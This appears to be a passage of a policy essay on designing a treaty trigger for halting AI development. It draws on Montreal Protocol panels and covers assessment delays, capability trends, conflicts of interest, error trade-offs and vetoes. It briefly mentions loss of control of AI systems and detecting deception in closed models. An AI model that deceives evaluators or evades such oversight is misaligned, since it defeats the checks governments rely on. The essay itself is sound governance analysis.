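|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Provisional change in the MIRI draft | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 months | From the Hugging Face breach to the UN panel's brief on loss of control | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | Usual minimum from a Montreal Protocol proposal to its effect | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 18 months | From the Nairobi review to the London limits | 5.9 times | 22.6 times |

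If systems could complete one-day tasks when a panel reported, the past trend implies that they could complete tasks of 6 to 23 working days by the time a London-style limit took effect. The trend covers only some kinds of software work, and it does not measure risk, which does not rise in proportion to task length. Over four years, the longest gap the Montreal Protocol allows between reviews, the same formula gives 116-fold to 4,096-fold growth, a range so large and wide that the trend should not be extrapolated that far.

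The trend could also change. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* notes that shortages of energy and high-quality data may slow growth. But a chart in the UN panel's report shows the doubling time falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 after October 2024. The panel also cites a Google figure that AI generates 75 per cent of new code, and says some forecasters expect this feedback to speed up progress further.

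A slow procedure could still work if governments started it early enough. Suppose they wanted a limit in force before AI systems could complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. They would have to start a 12-month procedure when systems could manage tasks of 20 to 49 hours, and an 18-month procedure at 7 to 27 hours. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol had an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which is too wide to show reliably whether it was time to start. Starting early also means acting on weaker evidence, which makes false alarms more likely.

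### Ways to act sooner

A standing panel saves time because its members are already in place. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not need UN approval for its findings, and it published its brief on loss of control about two months after the breach that prompted it. But the research the panel reviews may already be old. Its July report cites tests in which AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. The report warns that systems have improved since, so these results are "a floor, not a ceiling". A panel that had to make urgent findings would need current data from developers, and probably its own testers.

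Collecting that information can take most of the time. In 2003, governments made their first requests to keep using methyl bromide, the soil fumigant, after its phase-out date. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004), a background note on the committee that judged the requests, gives the chronology. Governments had to apply by 15 February 2003. The committee met in March, TEAP reported in May and governments discussed the report in July. Several governments sent more information in September, and the committee met again. The Parties failed to agree in November and decided only in March 2004, 13 months after the application deadline.

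The procedure still takes nearly a year, and a request that misses the January deadline normally waits for the next one. UNEP explains that the Parties allow faster authorisation in emergencies, but this only covers the use of chemicals that are already restricted. The Parties have no equivalent procedure for imposing a new restriction quickly.

Provisional measures would fill that gap only if they lasted until governments reached a decision, or if governments agreed in advance on a much faster procedure for confirming them. Under the MIRI draft, one official can change the limits for thirty days, during which task length would grow by only 10 to 19 per cent on the panel's figures. But if governments then needed a Montreal-style adjustment to make the change permanent, the provisional limit would lapse about eleven months before its replacement took effect.

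The remaining option is to have the controls in force from the start and require a finding only to relax them. A slow assessment would then delay development rather than protection. This solves the problem of speed more completely than the other remedies, but it requires governments to accept the restrictions before they agree on the danger. It also gives developers, who would lose money with each month of delay, the strongest reason to put pressure on the panel.

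### Fighting over the panel

A panel whose report could stop a company's largest project would face far more pressure than one that only informs a debate. Governments and companies could try to influence who sits on it, how it words its findings and what data it receives. The methyl bromide committee is the closest precedent, because its advice affected whether farmers in particular countries could keep using a product they depended on.

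The pressure began well before the first requests for exemptions. In the 1990s Ralph Ross, an official at the US Department of Agriculture, accused the committee's chairman, Jonathan Banks, of an "overt effort" to mislead the Parties about substitutes. Banks admitted that parts of a report had changed but denied deceiving anyone. He also complained of political pressure and misinformation from the industry's defenders. The exchange, which Fred Pearce reported in *New Scientist*, shows that a chairman could face personal accusations even when his committee's findings had no automatic effect, though it does not establish who was right.

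The dispute over exemptions was more serious. According to *Balancing Expertise* (2019), a study of the episode, the November 2003 meeting ended in deadlock because the committee had declined to rule on whether countries' claims that they lacked alternatives were valid. After the Parties revised its guidance, the committee recommended approving most of the exemptions. At the March 2004 meeting in Montreal, one committee member protested against the recommendation by setting up a table outside the hall with melons, vegetables and pistachios grown without methyl bromide.

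At the same meeting, the Parties ordered a review of the committee itself, covering how long members served, how the committee selected them, what expertise they had and what interests they disclosed. Parts of the review were justified. Only 12 of the 39 members came from developing countries, and 11 of the 39 had served for ten years or more. Members from industrialised countries had to find their own funding, usually from the governments, organisations or companies that employed them. But the timing suggests that governments pay closer attention to a panel's membership once its advice affects what their own industries may do.

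Disputes over wording can arise even when a text has no legal effect. According to UNEP, some delegations in Nairobi in 1989 objected to an economic conclusion that implied joint responsibility for the cost of protecting the ozone layer, and wanted it to recognise that developed countries had caused the problem. The IPCC's line-by-line approval gives governments more opportunity for such bargaining. The UN's AI panel controls its own text, so a government that feared its conclusions would have more reason to focus on influencing its appointments and data.

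Control over data may be the easiest way to influence an AI panel. In 2004 TEAP suggested that when a report would have to reveal a government's confidential information, the government should choose between allowing publication and having TEAP report without the information. An AI developer given the same choice could keep the most worrying test results out of a finding without having to dispute the finding itself. The UN panel points out that outsiders can check some methods of detecting deception in closed models only if developers give them deeper access to the models' internal workings.

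Gareau (2010) found that industry interests largely dominated civil society's representation in ozone politics, especially when the science was uncertain. The science of AI risk is less settled than the chemistry of methyl bromide was, and the companies involved are richer. An AI panel would therefore need stronger protection from industry influence than the ozone panels had in 2004.

### TEAP's rules on conflicts of interest

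The Parties rewrote TEAP's rules in 2012. Under UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, a conflict of interest is a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity, or appears to do so. The definition also covers interests that give someone an unfair advantage, and the interests of a member's partner or dependants. Members must disclose possible conflicts every year, report material changes within 30 days and say who pays for their participation.

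These rules do not exclude people with commercial ties. Helen Tope, who co-chairs the committee on medical uses and chemicals, declares that she consults for government and industry on climate change and ozone-depleting substances. Disclosure lets others judge whether such work bears on a particular question. In 2004 the co-chairs of the methyl bromide committee held its members' disclosure forms, but declarations such as Tope's are now public.

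If discussion does not settle a member's conflict of interest, three-quarters of TEAP's other members can exclude her from a defined area of work. On a panel of 20, this requires 15 of the other 19, so five colleagues can prevent it. The excluded member may still answer the panel's questions, so the panel can use her knowledge without giving her a say in the conclusion. The committee that advises on such disputes consists of the co-chairs of the Parties' working group and the president of their meeting's bureau. A halt panel would need more distance from governments, since these advisers could come from countries whose laboratories the panel was investigating.

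TEAP's rule on secrets would cause the most difficulty for an AI panel. A member may decline to disclose an interest to protect national security, intellectual property or commercial confidentiality, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. The rule is sensible for a panel with experts from many chemical firms, but if an AI panel copied it, an engineer who could not describe her work on an unreleased model would have to leave the discussion of the kind of model she knew best. The panel might do better to let a small group with members from rival countries examine such information under strict confidentiality.

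TEAP's rules also state that a strong opinion is not a conflict of interest. Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN's AI panel, said in a press release (United Nations, 2026) that the risks "to our species" were too high, which would not disqualify her under those rules. A company facing a halt would probably claim that she had prejudged the case. But a panel that excluded people with strong opinions would lose many of those who have studied the subject longest. TEAP tries to balance its members' views instead, and an AI panel could do the same by including experts who doubt that a halt is necessary.

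### Credible to whom?

Independence is only one reason why governments accept an assessment. Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson edited *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), a collection of case studies on why some assessments influence policy and others do not. They argue that an assessment needs credibility, legitimacy and relevance to influence policy. Its audience must believe its factual claims, think the process treated their interests and values fairly, and find that it answers a question they face when they can use the answer. Because these judgments depend on the audience, one government may trust a report that another doubts.

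Trying to improve one quality of an assessment can weaken another. The Nairobi synthesis was short and timely, but some delegations complained that they could not check it against the panels' reports. An urgent AI finding would give outsiders even less time to check it. Adding engineers from AI companies might make the finding more credible to developers but less legitimate to governments that have no such companies.

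A finding could start a halt only if the states with the most advanced AI obeyed it, so their views matter more than the average view across all states. The UN panel has broad support, but not from the United States, which has most of the computing power. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, making the panel more independent of governments would not necessarily help. American officials might trust a panel more if they had helped to choose its members and questions, provided China had the same rights and neither country could rewrite the panel's answers.

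### Letting states attach the consequence

One way to protect a panel is to have it only certify a fact, such as whether a model can break into well-defended systems without human help, and let a rule already agreed by states determine the consequence. The scientists would not have to say whether a halt would do more good than harm. The tuna commissions use catch formulas to divide the work this way.

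This division makes clear who is responsible for what. A government that regretted the halt could blame the rule it had signed and would have less reason to accuse the panel of making policy. But the panel's members would still know the consequences of their answer, and this could affect how they interpreted an ambiguous test.

Some questions also look factual but include a judgement about values. The methyl bromide committee had to say whether alternatives were "technically and economically feasible". A trial can show whether another fumigant kills the same pests, but not how much income a farmer should have to lose before that alternative stops being feasible. A treaty that asked an AI panel whether a risk was "unacceptable" would require a similar judgement. To leave the panel with only the factual question, governments would have to set the acceptable level of risk themselves.

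The rule must also cover cases in which the experts do not know. For methyl bromide requests, TEAP could recommend approval, say it was "unable to recommend" approval, or say it was "unable to assess" the request because information was missing. An AI panel would also need to be able to say that it could not assess a model. If that answer stopped training, developers would have a reason to provide data, but panel members could also trigger a halt by demanding more data than anyone could supply. Agreeing on a list of required data in advance would make that harder.

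### False alarms and missed alarms

Even an honest panel with full access would sometimes raise a false alarm, which would stop safe development, or miss a real danger and let development continue. Negotiators can design a treaty to make one of these errors rarer by accepting more of the other. How far they should do so depends on how much harm each error would cause.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a panel reviews 100 situations, of which 10 are dangerous, and that each halt causes 1 unit of loss whether or not it was necessary. A sensitive trigger catches most of the dangerous cases but also stops many safe ones. A strict trigger stops fewer safe cases but misses more of the dangerous ones.

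| | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases halted, out of 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Safe cases halted, out of 90 | 27 | 3 |
| Cost of all halts | 36 | 8 |
| Dangerous cases missed | 1 | 5 |
| Total cost if each miss costs 4 units | 40 | **28** |
| Total cost if each miss costs 50 units | **86** | 258 |

The two triggers do equal harm if a missed danger does 7 units of harm. Below that, the strict trigger does less harm, and above it the sensitive one does. Two governments could therefore accept the same test results and error rates but want different triggers because one fears a missed danger more. Scientists can estimate the error rates, but they have no special authority to judge how bad each error would be, which supports leaving the threshold to governments.

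The table leaves out how governments would react to false alarms and whether the world could recover from a missed danger. Three-quarters of the halts under the sensitive trigger are false alarms. After several of these, governments might ignore the next warning or leave the treaty, which weakens the case for that trigger. But averaging over 100 cases makes sense only if the world can recover from each miss. If one missed danger could cause irreversible harm on a large scale, governments could not make up for it by being right the next time, and the case for the sensitive trigger would be stronger.

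A sensitive trigger is easier to justify if the first halt is short. Suppose a second test quickly ended each false alarm, so that it caused a loss of only a tenth of a unit, while each justified halt still caused a loss of 1 unit. The total loss from halts would then be 11.7 units under the sensitive trigger and 5.3 under the strict one, and the break-even loss from a miss would fall from 7 units to 1.6. Provisional measures would therefore save time and also let governments act on weaker evidence, as long as the second test was reliable and halts ended when the evidence no longer supported them.

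### A veto for the leading AI states

Even a fast and independent assessment may not lead to a halt if a state can veto the halt. The state with the most advanced model is the most likely to receive an adverse finding and has the most to lose from a halt. If that state can veto the start of a halt, the trigger will tend to fail in the cases governments created it for, and will be little stronger than a duty to review.

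A veto over ending a halt, as in the MIRI draft, protects against lifting it too early, but it could also discourage a state from allowing a halt to begin. Negotiators could instead let a state object only after a fixed period, say 90 days, during which the halt would apply and inspectors would check the finding. An objecting state would then have better evidence available and would have to explain why it rejected that evidence.

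The Montreal Protocol's voting rules offer ways to protect important states without naming them, but they would work oddly for AI. Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment's supporters had to account for at least half of all the Parties' consumption. If an AI treaty instead measured computing power in the largest known clusters, the United States, with 75 per cent, could block any change alone, while China, with 15 per cent, could not and would presumably reject the rule. The double majority that replaced this rule in London would not avoid the problem either, because if the United States and China formed their own group, a majority would require both and each would have a veto.

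Even without a formal veto, a state could still block a halt by refusing inspectors, withholding test results or delaying appointments until the panel could not work. A treaty would need a rule for each case. For example, it could let the panel report without the missing members and treat withheld data as a reason to halt.

The leading AI states might not join a treaty that gave them no veto. The United States government now rejects any global scheme for controlling AI, so it seems unlikely to give foreign experts and a majority of other states the power to stop its leading companies. It did accept a treaty under which other countries could vote to tighten its CFC limits, but by then its main producer supported international controls, and under the 1987 rule a few large consuming countries could together block a change.

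A future government might weigh the choice differently, because a veto for the United States would almost certainly mean one for China. Each country would have to decide whether it cared more about being able to continue or about being sure that its rival would stop. A state confident of its lead would probably keep the veto, but one that feared either country might lose control of its AI systems might prefer that neither had one.

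A state that could not veto a halt could still withdraw from the treaty. If the treaty had a notice period like the Montreal Protocol's, the halt would legally bind that state for a year after it gave notice. The other states could use that year to check the finding and negotiate, but they would also have to prepare for the state to resume training when the year ended, or sooner if it broke the treaty.
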